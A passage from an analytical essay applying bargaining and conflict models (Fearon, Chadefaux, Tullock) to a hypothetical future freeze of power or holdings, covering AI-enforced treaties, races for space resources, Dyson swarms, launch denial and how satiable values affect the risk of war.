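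North therefore has a reason to refuse the first demand and fight, but in the model of slice-by-slice concessions mentioned earlier, the weaker side gives way. Fearon (1996) explains why in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*. In each period, one state announces a new division of the land, much as if it had just seized a strip, and the other accepts or goes to war. If the second state fights at once, it fights at the old odds, because the first state has had no time to turn its gains into strength. If it accepts, it gets another period of peace but faces worse odds in the next. If the odds change smoothly with the land, some demand is always small enough that the benefit of peace exactly offsets the worse odds, and the first state does best to demand that much.

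If a side's chance of winning equals its share of the land, each slice is *C*(1 − *b*)² of the continent, where *C* is the cost of war to the side giving way, measured in periods of the continent's yield. If *C* is 5 and *b* is 0.99, a slice is 0.05% of the continent. Patient states concede very little at a time because they worry about how each concession will affect their later bargaining.

Fearon also finds that a state that loses some land will not necessarily lose all of it. If gaining one percentage point of the land raises a state's chance of winning by less than one point, concessions tend towards a stable and fairly even division, provided both sides are equally good at turning land into strength. If it raises the chance by more than one point, a state that starts with a clear lead gradually absorbs nearly everything. Frozen power would be stable in the first case but not in the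 second. South should therefore care about how steeply strength rises with land, as well as whether land is cumulative.

The danger of war returns if gaining one strip of land sharply raises a state's chance of winning. In an extreme case that Fearon describes, a river divides a continent equally between two states, North and South, and whoever gets an army across it can conquer the rest quickly. Suppose South has a 70 per cent chance of winning while each side holds its own bank. War is then worth 63 per cent of the continent to South and 27 per cent to North. South already has 50 per cent, so it wants at least 13 points more, which North would gladly give up to avoid a war. But that land is on North's side of the river, and once South had a foothold there, it would be nearly certain to win a war and could demand 90 per cent or more. North would therefore rather fight for its 27 per cent.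 Both would be better off if South took only 13 points, but North would not believe a promise to stop there.

Even this transfer would be safe if North made it just before holdings froze, because South would have no time to use its foothold across the river. North could hand over the 13 points on the last day and lose nothing more, and a patient South could wait until then. In the smooth case too, the final concession can be much larger than the earlier ones, because it cannot affect later bargaining. With *C* at 5 and *b* at 0.99, the final concession is 5 per cent of the continent, a hundred times the size of the ones before it.

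### Bargaining over the shift itself

Under frozen power, North could try to calm South by limiting its own future strength. Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, asks why rising states in the standard models never do this. In his two-period model, an offer divides both territory and the military resources that decide who would win a war. He proves that if states can bargain over both and know each other's strength and aims, they never fight, however large or sudden the coming shift in power. A rising state that gives up weapons lowers its chance of winning next year, so it no longer has a reason to break the agreement.

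In the original forecast, North would have to give up enough strength to lower its final chance of winning from 80 per cent to 61 to satisfy a very patient South. Peace on those terms would be worth 55 per cent of the continent to North, compared with the 45 per cent it could expect if South attacked today.

States have often made deals of this kind. After the First World War, Britain faced an American naval programme backed by a larger economy, and Japan was also building quickly. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the main naval powers agreed to limit their fleets and, by Chadefaux's count, to destroy 15 existing and 11 unfinished ships. When Russian victories over Turkey after 1769 alarmed Austria, Russia helped restore the balance by giving Austria a share of Poland. In 1951 France, West Germany and four other countries put their coal and steel industries under a common authority,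 which could give early warning if a member began to rearm, though it could not physically prevent it.

These cases show that governments bargain over power, but not that the bargains prevented wars. Chadefaux argues that successful restraint is hard to observe, since a state that expects trouble may never start the build-up. This is plausible, but it makes his claim hard to test. The naval treaty also did not last. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave. A country that scraps its battleships can build new ones because it still has its shipyards. Under frozen power, North would have to refrain from rebuilding for as long as South wanted to feel safe.

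Chadefaux discusses several other reasons such bargains might fail, including that training, morale and knowledge are hard to give up. He thinks this matters less than it seems, because they multiply an army's strength but can't replace the army, so a state can compensate by cutting its army. Even so, the shift that South fears comes from ten years of inventions, which North cannot forget. North could share them, which would be a better remedy than cutting its forces if South could use them.

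Some capabilities also come only in large units. A state with its first nuclear weapon cannot give up a third of the advantage the weapon provides. Giving up the weapon may make it the vulnerable side, but a smaller concession may not stop its rival from attacking.

A harder problem arises when the same asset provides both wealth and strength. China, for instance, might be unwilling to slow its economic growth just to reassure its neighbours. Chadefaux shows that war can then occur even when power changes smoothly with territory, if the rising side is much less patient than the declining one. The declining side wants a great deal of land now to protect its position later, but the rising side cares too much about the present to give it up. A coming freeze could easily produce this mismatch. If South's rulers care about the next million years and North's cabinet cares about the next election,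 North will think South's demands absurd.

Weapons that North scraps to satisfy South are also no longer available against a neighbour on its other border, so the more neighbours North has, the more security it gives up. North's leaders must survive opposition at home too. After the Japanese prime minister Osachi Hamaguchi accepted new naval limits in 1930, a gunman tried to kill him. And even a sincere government cannot guarantee what its successors will do.

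### Visible and hidden arming

Chadefaux's bargain requires South to know how strong North is becoming. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, argue that most large and rapid shifts of power come from a state's decisions to invest in its military, not from unplanned economic growth. If a rival can see these investments perfectly, the threat of a preventive attack deters the state from arming, and peace prevails. If the rival cannot see them, the state may be tempted to arm in secret and present the result as a fait accompli, and the rival may attack on inconclusive evidence.

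A small example shows how weak that evidence can be. Suppose the federations each hold half of the continent, their armies are equal, and both care almost entirely about the years after the freeze. A secret programme would give North an 80 per cent chance of winning and leave South with at most 28 per cent of the continent. Attacking before the programme is complete would be worth 45 per cent of the continent to South. If South could see everything, it would attack as soon as the programme began. North would expect this, so it would settle for its half.

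If South cannot observe North at all, whether it should attack depends on how strongly it suspects North. Peace is worth 50 per cent to South if North is innocent and 28 per cent if North is guilty, so South does better to attack once it thinks the chance of guilt is above 23 per cent. If South attacked at exactly that level of suspicion, North would be innocent more than three times out of four. Governments do act on such suspicions, as the United States did when it invaded Iraq in 2003 over weapons programmes that inspectors never found.

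In the model in *Peaceful Uncertainty*, states have to estimate future shifts of power from past and present capabilities, and commitment problems cause fewer wars than in models where states know those shifts in advance. Hidden arming is more dangerous than this general uncertainty because North can exploit South's ignorance.

South also has measures short of war. In *Hedging for Better Bets*, a declining state is unsure whether its rival's aims conflict with its own and responds with limited containment. This reduces what a hostile rival could gain by pretending to be friendly, so friendly behaviour becomes better evidence of friendly aims. Preventive war is then rational only if the declining state knows the two sides' goals are incompatible. If two federations each want the whole continent, containment would only confirm that their goals are incompatible.

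### Treaties enforced by AI

The treaty giving South 48 per cent of the land failed only because nobody could enforce it against a stronger North. In his essay for Forethought, MacAskill suggests that artificial general intelligence (AI that can do more or less any intellectual work that people can) could one day enforce such treaties.

He starts with a single ruling power that wants to make a constitution permanent. It trains an AI system to understand the constitution and to aim to enforce it. It then gives the system control over the country's police and military machines, or builds those machines to obey the constitution themselves. It stores copies of the system in several places so that no single attack can destroy them all. As later versions learn and change, it reloads the original to check that they still have the same goal.

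Two countries could do much the same with a treaty. Each would also need proof that all the other's military and law-enforcement AI systems and robots were loyal to the treaty. MacAskill thinks this is possible in principle, if researchers learn to understand a neural network's internal workings well enough to predict what it will do. He expects both sides would often want such treaties, though not necessarily permanent ones, to avoid the waste of economic conflict or war.

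If it worked, a treaty like this would solve South's problem under frozen power. North would still be nominally stronger, but its own weapons would not carry out orders to break the agreement, so the treaty would turn frozen power into something close to frozen holdings.

The federations would have to do most of this work before the shift, while South can still refuse bad terms. They would have to trust the method used to train the systems, because a mistake in the goal could last as long as the treaty. They would also have to look for undeclared machines, because understanding a robot's neural network would show whether that robot was loyal, but not whether there was a factory hidden in the mountains. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), which examines ways to check compliance with several possible AI agreements, makes the general point that whether such agreements are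 politically feasible can depend on whether states can tell if others are complying.

The changeover would also be risky. If South rebuilt its army to obey the treaty a month before North did, it would be defenceless against any treaty-breaking attack that its new machines failed to recognise in time. The two sides would have to convert their forces in small matching steps, or the conversion could cause a sudden jump in the odds, like the one that makes land across the river dangerous.

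### Running out of time

According to *The Armed Peace* (Leventoğlu and Slantchev 2007), a shift of power causes war only if it is too fast for any bargaining while it is under way. A slow shift allows small adjustments along the way. A freeze may be fast and hard to date, and MacAskill expects advanced AI to compress much of the remaining invention into years or decades.

South's time to negotiate also ends before the freeze takes effect. If conquering the disputed land would take a year, South cannot credibly threaten to seize it once less than a year remains, and North then has no reason to hand anything over. Late transfers, which would be safest for North, therefore help South only if it could win a war very quickly.

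The two sides also may not settle as soon as they can. In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, Fearon (1998) argues that when states expect to deal with each other for a long time, agreements become easier to enforce but harder to reach, because each side has more to gain by holding out for better terms. In the transfer example, South would like 24 points and North would like to give 14. If the result will last forever, each side has a strong reason to hold out over the ten-point difference, even as the date approaches.

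Bargaining is slower when a side's strength is hidden. If South has a 60 per cent chance of winning but North puts South's chance at 45, North will think that a single point of land is enough to secure peace. Rivals can correct such mistakes through crises and failed offers if they have decades ahead of them, but near a freeze they may have to correct them by fighting.

A first-strike advantage can prevent peace even when both sides are fully informed and have agreed on a division. Leventoğlu and Slantchev model war as a series of battles with talks before each one. A side that attacks while the other stands down cannot collapse in that battle, so a surprise attack is tempting unless the victim can threaten a long and costly war in return. That threat is hard to believe because both sides would rather settle at the next round of talks.

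Suppose each battle has a 30 per cent chance of eliminating one side. By their condition, if everything the two sides own and are fighting over could fund twelve or more battles, no division can keep the peace at the start, even if both could bind themselves to fight to the end. Fighting can eventually make peace possible, because it destroys the wealth that made a surprise attack attractive. By then both sides may be worse off than if they had given up the prize at the beginning.

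Freezing holdings could make surprise attacks even more tempting. A side that seized land on the last day would not face a long war, because the freeze would leave its victim no time to fight back. The federations could reduce the danger by pulling their armies back from the border, as the French government did in July 1914 when it ordered its troops to withdraw ten kilometres. The French commander, General Joffre, later had the order reversed.

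Some goods are difficult to transfer at any speed. A coin toss for a holy city has the same weakness as one for a throne, and a freeze makes it worse, because a loser who already held the city would only have to stall until the freeze began. A neutral guard that both sides trusted would have to hold the city before the toss. Distant territory is even harder to transfer. North can sign away its claim to a star system that no ship has reached, but it cannot hand the system over, and after the freeze the system will belong to whoever got there first.

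## Seizing unclaimed resources before ownership becomes permanent

Suppose a large empty island lies off the coast of the continent. Either federation could settle it, and all holdings will freeze in ten years. Whichever lands first will keep the island for good. Neither has to take anything from the other, and the island has no owner to bargain with or fight.

South's motive for a preventive attack came from North's rise, but both federations would want to reach the island first even if their armies were equal today and stayed equal forever. When power is shifting, the rising side usually tries to keep the peace for the time being. In the race for the island, neither side has a reason to delay, because waiting only risks letting the other claim it first.

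North and South would lose less by agreeing to split the island than by racing for it, just as they would lose less by a treaty than by a war, but the split has the same commitment problem. If South keeps its ships in harbour as agreed, North can settle both halves. In ordinary times South could hope to buy or conquer its half back later, but once holdings freeze, it can only buy it. If power freezes instead, the race matters less, because the stronger federation can take the island no matter who settled it.

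### What rivals spend on a race

The economist Gordon Tullock introduced the standard model of such contests in 1980. Each rival chooses how much to spend, and its chance of winning equals its share of the total spending. Suppose the island is worth 100 and South spends 25. If North also spends 25, it wins half the time and comes out 25 ahead on average. Spending 20 would leave it 24.4 ahead, and spending 30 would leave it 24.5 ahead, so it has no reason to change. Together, the two federations use up half the island's value competing for it.

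With *n* equal rivals, each spends (*n* − 1)/*n*² of the prize, and the total comes to (*n* − 1)/*n*.

| Equal rivals | Each spends, % of prize | Together they spend, % | Average gain for each, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| 3 | 22 | 67 | 11 |
| 10 | 9 | 90 | 1 |

Ten rivals who could have had a tenth each by agreement end up with a hundredth each.

These figures assume that the rivals are equally capable, care only about their average gain, choose their spending at the same time and never get any of it back. They also assume that every rival has enough resources to spend as much as it wants, which is badly wrong in space. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) points out that less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth. If each federation has 1 unit of resources and the prize is worth a billion, each would like to spend 250 million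 units on the race but can spend only what it can spare from its 1 unit.

The waste is then at most two billionths of the prize, but the people alive at the time could still be giving up much of what they live on.

In the basic model, if everybody spends all they have, a country with 60 per cent of the world's resources can expect 60 per cent of the prize. Forethought treats it as an open question whether such a country could take more than 90 per cent of the solar system. Some contests magnify small advantages, and economists represent this by raising each side's spending to some power before comparing the two. The power would have to be about 5.4 for 60 per cent of the spending to give a 90 per cent chance of winning. A country that spent 50 per cent more than its rival would then be nine times as likely to win.

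### Claiming too early

A rule that gives unowned things to the first person who takes them encourages people to take them before they have any use for them. Suppose that mining a certain asteroid will become profitable in 30 years, when the mine will be worth 200. Staking a claim costs 50 at any time, and everybody discounts the future by 5 per cent a year. A sole owner would wait 30 years, pay 50 and keep 150.

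If anybody can claim the asteroid, waiting is dangerous, because a rival can claim it a little earlier and still make money. The claim becomes worth its cost about 28 years before the mine is profitable, so somebody stakes it then, in the second year. At that point the cost equals the claim's entire value, so the asteroid makes nobody richer, even though nobody fought over it.

The loss is smaller when one claimant has a clear advantage than when the claimants are closely matched. If North could stake the claim for 30 while everybody else had to pay 50, North would only need to move just before the claim's value reached 50, when the others would find it worthwhile. North would then keep 20 of that value.

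Current space law tends to favour whoever takes a resource first. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bars states from claiming sovereignty over celestial bodies, but it doesn't settle who owns what is mined from them. According to *Space governance*, an overview by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, the United States passed a law in 2015 giving its citizens and companies property rights in space, and Luxembourg and the United Arab Emirates have since adopted similar rules. The main space powers did not join the 1979 Moon Agreement, which set stricter terms for natural resources. A company that mined an asteroid and turned it into solar panels around the Sun would therefore have a fair legal case for keeping the metal and the electricity.

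### When winning today makes tomorrow easier

Michelle Garfinkel and Stergios Skaperdas, in *Conflict without Misperceptions or Incomplete Information* (2000), give a reason equal rivals might fight over a resource they could divide peacefully. A settlement is better in the short run because it avoids the destruction of war. But winning now can bring an advantage that grows over time, and both sides give up their chance at it if they settle. In their model, war becomes more likely as the rivals care more about the future.

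Suppose two equal rivals jointly hold 100 units of a resource, and whatever they don't spend on arms doubles every round. If they settle, each must keep an army to protect its half, and the two armies together take 40 per cent of the total each round. In the first round, the remaining 60 units double to 120, so their joint wealth grows by a fifth. At that rate, each has about 310 units after ten rounds.

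If they fight in the first round instead, the war destroys a fifth of what the armies have left over. The winner takes the rest, never has to arm again, and has about 49,000 units after ten rounds. An even chance of 49,000 units is worth far more on average than 310 for certain.

Reducing the military burden to 2 per cent makes settling slightly better over ten rounds, leaving each side with about 41,800, compared with an average of 40,100 from fighting. But the cost of the armies keeps compounding, so fighting is ahead from the thirteenth round onwards. In Powell's argument about the cost of deterrence, described earlier, the rivals lose a steady sum every year, whereas here they also lose what that money would have grown into.

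All this depends on victory being final. Garfinkel and Syropoulos (2015), in *Trade openness and the settlement of domestic disputes*, make the same assumption in a model of two groups contesting a country's oil-bearing land, where the winner of a war holds all the land forever and never has to arm again. They admit that the assumption is "not innocuous". If the loser could fight again, the winner would have to keep arming and might lose the advantage of having fought. They are thinking of a defeat that destroys the loser's organisation and perhaps its will to fight.

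A freeze of holdings would make victory final without any such collapse. It would also let peaceful rivals disband their armies, so the saving from having won would stop growing once the freeze begins. The size of that saving therefore depends on how much growth is still to come before then, which might be modest on Earth but could be very large in space.

### The energy of the Sun

The nearest large resource in space is sunlight, which people could collect with a Dyson swarm, a vast number of solar panels or mirrors orbiting the Sun. A swarm that caught a thousandth of the Sun's output would collect over a million times the solar energy that reaches the Earth.

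*Eternity in Six Hours* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg, sketches a way to build a Dyson swarm, a large group of solar collectors orbiting the sun. Machines mine Mercury and turn the material into solar collectors, which power more mining. The power supply grows about tenfold every four years. The machines finish dismantling Mercury after 31 years, with most of the mass coming in the last four. Eight years before the end, the project would have about a hundredth of its final power, and most people would probably see it as a large mining operation.

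Armstrong and Sandberg allowed five years to turn raw material into working collectors, but advanced robots may be much faster. If an initial plant weighing a million tonnes could double its mass every month, it would match the mass of Mercury after about 48 doublings, or four years. This calculation ignores the need to shed waste heat and the scarce ingredients required for things like computers and engines, either of which could limit the rate of growth.

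If the two armed rivals in the earlier example faced each other for forty-eight rounds, one for each doubling, a military burden of only half of one per cent would make fighting at the start better than settling, provided the war destroys no more than a fifth and the rivals value distant rounds as highly as near ones.

Today's industry is very far from building a self-copying mine, and firms now work separately, with little money, on most of the technologies involved. Equipment in space also has to survive radiation and send its power across millions of kilometres. A swarm is still possible, but these obstacles make it hard to believe that one could be built in secret. Closing the gap quickly would take a research programme larger than Apollo, which rivals would notice. An ordinary asteroid-mining programme could hide the purpose for longer, since the early stages look the same.

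### What a head start is worth

Suppose North and South both build swarms of machines from the same supply of material. The swarms double at the same rate, but North starts earlier. If North's lead is *L* and the doubling time is *h*, its swarm has doubled *L*/*h* more times than South's, so it is 2 to the power *L*/*h* times as large and remains so when the material runs out.

| North's lead, in doubling times | Split when resources run out | South's share, per cent |
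|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 to 1 | 33 |
| 2 | 4 to 1 | 20 |
| 5 | 32 to 1 | 3 |
| 10 | 1,024 to 1 | 0.1 |

The total amount of resources does not affect how they are split. At Armstrong and Sandberg's rate, doubling takes about 14 months, so a lead of five doublings is about six years. If doubling takes one month, the same lead is five months, which leaves a rival government little time to notice and build its own mine.

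South could try to make up for starting late by starting with more equipment. If a swarm's collecting area grows eightyfold in its first four years, a rival that starts four years late needs 40 billion dollars' worth of equipment to catch up with a leader that started with 500 million. A rich country might find the money, but it might not have enough rockets to launch the equipment.

The calculation understates the follower's disadvantage if the leader's machines also grow faster. In a November 2026 Forethought podcast, Avi Parrack, a former researcher there, and Tom Davidson discussed several advantages of going first, including scarce orbital positions, more chances to learn from mistakes, and material that doesn't have to be launched from Earth. If these made South's doubling time 10% longer than North's, South would fall behind by a further factor of about 12 by the time North had doubled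 40 times.

Growth could also speed up as an economy gets larger. Forethought's essay on outgrowing the world illustrates this with a formula in which a country of initial size *Y* reaches *Y*/(1 − *kYt*) after time *t*. Suppose two isolated countries have sizes 60 and 40, and *k* is set so that the larger one's output would become infinite in year ten. After nine years their sizes are 600 and 100, so a lead of 1.5 to 1 has become 6 to 1. Real economies can't reach infinite output, and the two countries would not really be isolated. The smaller could trade and copy inventions that the larger had spent years on. The essay treats copying as the most serious objection to the idea that one country could outgrow all the others.

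Copying a leader's technology does less to undo a seizure of resources than to erase a technological lead. Forethought argues that a country which leads only in technology will eventually run out of things to invent, and the others will then catch up. If it has meanwhile taken the solar system's resources in proportion to its temporary lead, the others will catch up in knowledge but have nowhere to apply it. This gives the leader its own closing window, so it should want to convert its technological lead into territory before the lead disappears, even if nobody threatens it.

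All these figures depend on one side starting first, but it is unclear why the other would wait. A country with machines that can copy themselves has every reason to use them at once, on Earth if not in space. Sitting out a year of such growth would be like skipping a century of ordinary growth. If both sides get the machines at the same time, they start at the same time and the split is roughly equal.

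Gaps could still arise by choice, if one country built up its industry at home while another, perhaps a poorer one, put an extravagant share of its income into space. They could also arise because one country got the technology first. If machines doubled every year, a six-month delay in copying it would matter little, as the leader would end up with about 1.4 times as much as the follower. If they doubled every month, the leader would end up with 64 times as much.

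### Finders keepers among the stars

Sending spacecraft beyond the solar system would take little energy compared with what a swarm collects. In his essay for Forethought, MacAskill estimates that a few minutes or hours of the Sun's total output could send small spacecraft at close to the speed of light to every star system in the Milky Way and every other galaxy within reach. A party with a thousandth of the Sun's output could supply the equivalent of an hour of its total output in six weeks. The spacecraft would carry an AI and small robots able to build an industry on arrival.

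MacAskill argues that if the rule for allocating stars is "finders keepers", the groups with the most power when settlement begins could keep that power indefinitely. An auction would favour whoever was richest at the time. Either way, a distribution of wealth or power that might have lasted only a few decades on Earth would determine who owned nearly everything.

Two probes sent to the same star at the same speed arrive in the order in which they left, whereas two mining operations can grow side by side and share the material in some ratio. If North launches a year before South and aims at every star, it reaches every star a year earlier, and South gets nothing unless its probes are faster.

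Speed can beat a head start over long distances. Suppose North's probes travel at 80 per cent of the speed of light, and South launches ten years later with probes that travel at 90 per cent. North arrives first at stars within 72 light-years, and South arrives first everywhere else, which is nearly the whole galaxy. If the speeds are 99 and 99.9 per cent, North's lead holds out to about 1,100 light-years, still a small part of a galaxy roughly 100,000 light-years across. A power that rushes to launch slower probes could therefore lose most of the galaxy to a rival that launches later.

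A country could also lose the race for the stars because it neglected the Sun. Without a swarm of solar collectors, it might use lasers to push a light sail towards a nearby star, and it might need lasers again to slow the sail on arrival. A rival that controlled the Sun's energy in the meantime could block the braking beam, and the craft would fly past its target. The rival could also send faster probes of its own. The race for the stars therefore depends heavily on the race for the solar system, which may depend on who leads in AI and robotics on Earth.

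The economist Robin Hanson's *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998) models the colonization of space. Colonists hop from one "oasis" of resources to the next, launching seeds from each. They may set out with many different aims, but if nothing can travel faster than light, the colonists at the leading edge will be those whose ancestors put the most effort into getting there, because everyone else has fallen behind. Selection therefore produces the race that a government's decision produces in the earlier examples.

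Suppose one lineage spends 90 per cent of the resources in every system it reaches on launching seeds, another spends half, and each gets new systems in proportion to what it spends. After ten hops, the first has over 350 times as many new systems as the second, but it has used up 90 per cent of the resources in every system it passed through.

This undoes the reassuring result about small budgets. The first probes take almost no resources compared with the stars they might claim. After that, the racers can use what they capture to keep racing, even if they waste most of it. 80,000 Hours similarly worries that the openness of space might reward "the most greedy pioneers", who aim to claim more territory than their neighbours.

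### Could the winner hold on to it?

Claiming a resource first is of little use if a later arrival can take it. Within the solar system, a latecomer could probably do this, at least for a while, by building its solar collectors closer to the Sun and shading the first party's collectors. The first party would then move inwards too, and the race would continue until somebody reached an orbit where the equipment could not get rid of its heat. The advantage would go to whoever designed the most heat-resistant collector. A treaty could protect the first owner by assigning orbits.

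Star systems seem easier to defend. An attacker a hundred light-years away sees the defences as they were a century earlier. After its weapons arrive, it has to wait another century to learn the result, and the defenders can use that time and the energy of a whole star to make repairs. They can also surround the system with dust clouds, which would absorb the first shots and warn them of the rest.

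But only an established settlement has those advantages. A probe that landed last year has a few robots and perhaps a small power plant, and a rival probe arriving now would meet it on nearly equal terms. The first arrival needs a lead at least as long as the time it takes to fortify the system. If that takes 20 years, a one-year lead at every star gives North only a slightly better chance in each of thousands of fights. A ten-year head start at launch also shrinks on the way if the pursuer is faster, so the most dangerous systems to settle would be those near the distance where the pursuer catches up.

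80,000 Hours concedes that space might favour attackers. If so, rushing to claim stars would be a poor use of resources, and any freeze would fix who holds power rather than who owns which stars.

### Shutting the others out

A leading country that doubts it can hold everything against latecomers might prefer to stop them from leaving Earth. Forethought's *Space Debris and Launch Denial* (2025) examines one method. The country first sends out machines that can survive and build an industry without help from Earth. It then fills the orbits around Earth with small debris, so that nobody can follow until its settlement is too strong to challenge.

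A rocket leaving Earth spends only about eight minutes in the crowded orbits, and at present roughly one launch in two million would suffer a mission-ending collision, so blocking departure would take a lot of debris. By the note's formula, about 59,000 tons of millimetre-sized particles would cause each rocket an average of ten fatal collisions, and other countries would then need some 15,000 launches for an even chance of getting one rocket through. The note gives the weight as 6,000 tons, apparently because of an error in converting kilograms. The Washington Examiner's *SpaceX has a monopoly — but that's not a problem* (2026) puts SpaceX's deliveries to orbit at just over 2,200 tons for the whole of 2025, a rate at which launching 59,000 tons would take 27 years.

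Larger rockets would reduce this to about 400 flights. But the formula assumes that every particle is the ideal size and destroys what it hits, and Forethought expects the real requirement to be perhaps 10 to 1,000 times greater. Shielding would raise it further, because at these speeds even a thin outer sheet breaks a fragment into a cloud of much smaller ones. Launching that much sand would also be conspicuous, and other countries could bomb the launch sites. If the leader could fight them all off, it could probably have dominated the Earth directly.

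Launching rock from the Moon would take much less energy, and the Moon is harder to attack, but the rock would swing round the Earth and head back out unless something slowed it down. Slowing it with the atmosphere could take three to six months, giving the victims time to respond. In the comments on *Could space debris block access to outer space*, the author said that debris now seemed much less important for long-term strategy than it had before the research, though other ways of blocking launches might work better.

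One candidate, satellites that intercept missiles, is already under development for another purpose. Forethought's *Could Space Debris Block Access to Outer Space?* notes that armed forces very likely think about stopping nuclear missiles in their boost phase, the first few minutes of flight while the engines are still burning. A satellite that can hit a missile then could probably also hit a rocket carrying mining robots. The American missile-defence programme Golden Dome calls for large numbers of such interceptors in orbit, according to *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (2026), from the Foreign Policy Research Institute (FPRI), a think tank. The idea dates from a 1961 Air Force programme, but launches have since become cheap. SpaceX has carried over 80 per cent of the mass that the world sends to orbit every year since 2023, and Parrack and Davidson discuss why its new Starship rocket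 could raise the American share of launch capacity to about 99 per cent.

They also discuss whether the United States could use that lead to lock rivals out of space, and whether dominance there could break nuclear deterrence. Parrack expects the country to develop the ability to break deterrence but refrain from using it. Rivals could resist a lockout by jamming, hacking, using ground-based lasers, and striking the few launch pads in Florida and Texas that the system depends on.

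### Whether a grab would provoke an attack

Seizing unclaimed resources can create an enemy even if there was none at the start. If North takes the Sun's energy, it will soon be able to overpower South on Earth as well, so its mining programme gives South a motive for preventive attack that it lacked when the armies were equal. In the earlier model, a very patient South that expects North to go from even odds to certain victory will attack if the chance of ruining both sides is below one in three.

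The attack might not have to be so dangerous. A young mining colony depends on supplies from Earth, and a missile strike on a launch pad or a virus in a control centre could set it back by years. Such sabotage is much less risky than a general war, so South needs less provocation to try it. But South has to decide early, while the programme still looks small. If the programme grows tenfold every four years, then twelve years before completion it has a thousandth of its final power and may still be easy to stop. Four years before completion, it has a tenth, and stopping it could be impossible.

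Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* sets aside military responses, the most obvious check on the process it describes. One reader who commented on the essay thought even a small nation could easily outgrow everybody else if it had a head start of years, or perhaps only months, in using AI to improve AI, so long as the rest of the world did not attack it or impose a very strong trade embargo. Other countries seem especially unlikely to leave a small nation alone.

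North could try to prevent the attack by promising to leave other countries' territory alone, and Forethought thinks such a promise might be credible. If defence on Earth had become so strong that North could not break its word, South would lose only its share of space, and a government that had never planned to go there might accept that. Otherwise, South would have to trust a neighbour with a million times its energy supply. Sharing the mine would be more convincing, because an attack would then destroy South's property too, but North would have to offer the share while North's own part was still small enough for South to threaten.

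## How much the parties stand to gain, and what they do not know

Whether South would fight for a share of the Sun depends on what it would do with the energy. So far the federations have valued every part of the continent equally, so a 50% chance of getting all of it was as good as getting half for certain. Few people feel that way about what they need to live. A family with one good farm, for example, would not bet it on a coin toss to win a second farm.

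### Proportional and satiable values

A party has *proportional* values if twice the resources are worth twice as much to it, and *satiable* values if a modest share nearly satisfies it. A government that wants to create as many happy lives as possible has proportional values, since twice the energy can support about twice as many lives. A government that wants its citizens to be safe, healthy and rich has satiable values.

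Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill use gambles to measure how much better one future is than another. In *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), they count future A as more than twice as good as future B if a 50–50 gamble between A and near-term extinction is better than a guarantee of B.

Suppose South trusts North to leave it 30 per cent of the continent after the freeze, but no more. A war now has a 10 per cent chance of ruining both sides. Otherwise South has a 40 per cent chance of taking everything and a 60 per cent chance of losing everything. South's expected share is 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 if it fights and 0.30 if it settles. If South values territory in proportion to the share it holds, it fights.

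Now suppose a share *s* is worth *s*/(*s* + 0.01) to South. One per cent of the continent is worth 0.5, 30 per cent is worth 0.968, and the whole continent is worth only slightly more, 0.990. The war is worth 0.36 × 0.990 = 0.356, so South settles. It would settle even if it were sure to win any war that didn't ruin both sides, because 0.9 × 0.990 is 0.891, which is still less than 0.968.

This would remove most of the reason for governments with ordinary wants to fight a last war, but a government that is easily satisfied can be exploited because it will settle for little. Suppose North and South have equal armies today, but North will have an 80 per cent chance of winning a war fought after power is frozen. For an easily satisfied South, fighting after the freeze would be no better than a guaranteed 0.2 per cent of the continent, so a greedy North could offer it little more than that. Fighting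 today is as good as a guaranteed 0.8 per cent. If South expects North to press its full advantage later, it attacks today.

The remedy is small, though. North only has to convince South that South will always have one per cent, and a single well-fortified province might be enough.

Many governments would want some things of each kind. Say that nine-tenths of what South values is a safe homeland, and the other tenth grows with its share of the stars. A guaranteed 30 per cent of the stars brings its total to 0.93 out of 1. A war with a 40 per cent chance of winning them all brings it to 0.94, provided the fighting can't reach home. South would therefore fight unless the war had more than about a one per cent chance of destroying the homeland. An otherwise cautious government could be quite reckless about a distant war.

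### Which values would be common

Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, expect most people's and organisations' desire for wealth to be satiable, and think the same is plausible for individuals' desire for power. They suggest that most people would rather be certain of controlling one life, their own, than have a 10 per cent chance of controlling ten. They also point out that abundance makes sharing cheap. If the world economy were 50 to 75 times larger than in 2017, 5 per cent of its output would give everybody alive $40,000 a year.

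Moorhouse and MacAskill are less reassured by abundance in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025). They argue that people who become millions of times richer will have met all the wants that can be satisfied, so they will spend the rest of their wealth on things they never get enough of. Some will spend it on helping others. Some may want another thousand years of bliss, more copies of themselves, or galaxies as collector's items. Some may want grander works of art than their rivals have, which two rivals can't both get however resources are divided.

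The essay's rough guess is that if one person in *N* is altruistic, altruists would make up about ten in *N* of the people whose values are roughly proportional. Taken literally, and if all the altruists have proportional values, this means that about a tenth of all people would have such values.

The two predictions fit together if they describe different times. Wants that are satiable today will still matter to governments deciding whether to fight before a freeze, because they will still have cities and citizens to lose. Moorhouse and MacAskill make a similar point about bargaining. People who made a deal now might get most of what they want from goods they need only in modest amounts. Once they were very rich, they would already have those goods and would be bargaining over things they want without limit.

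One side wanting everything is not enough to make war likely. If the armies are equal and war destroys a tenth of the continent, a proportional North needs 45 per cent of it to keep the peace today and a satiable South needs less than 1 per cent, which leaves more than half to bargain over. If both parties were proportional, each would need 45 per cent, leaving only a tenth.

### Trade and threats

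Rivals who want different things can do better than splitting everything equally. In Moorhouse and MacAskill's example, most people want a future that is wonderful by common-sense standards, and a smaller group wants as much wellbeing as possible, wherever it can exist. The majority could take the Milky Way and the minority all the other reachable galaxies, and both would get nearly everything they wanted. Groups can also trade because they differ in which places they prefer, how patient they are, or how they feel about risk. Sometimes the same resources can serve two aims. For example, people who care only about bliss and people who care mostly about wisdom could build a society that is both blissful and wise.

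Such trades can remove the reason for a war. Suppose the federations find a way to use the continent together that gives each 75 per cent of what it would get from owning the whole. Even with an 80 per cent chance of winning, North could expect only 72 per cent from a war that destroys a tenth of everything, so it would have no reason to break the arrangement. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* (2013) similarly argues that groups with different values may each expect to do better from a compromise than from a winner-takes-all fight.

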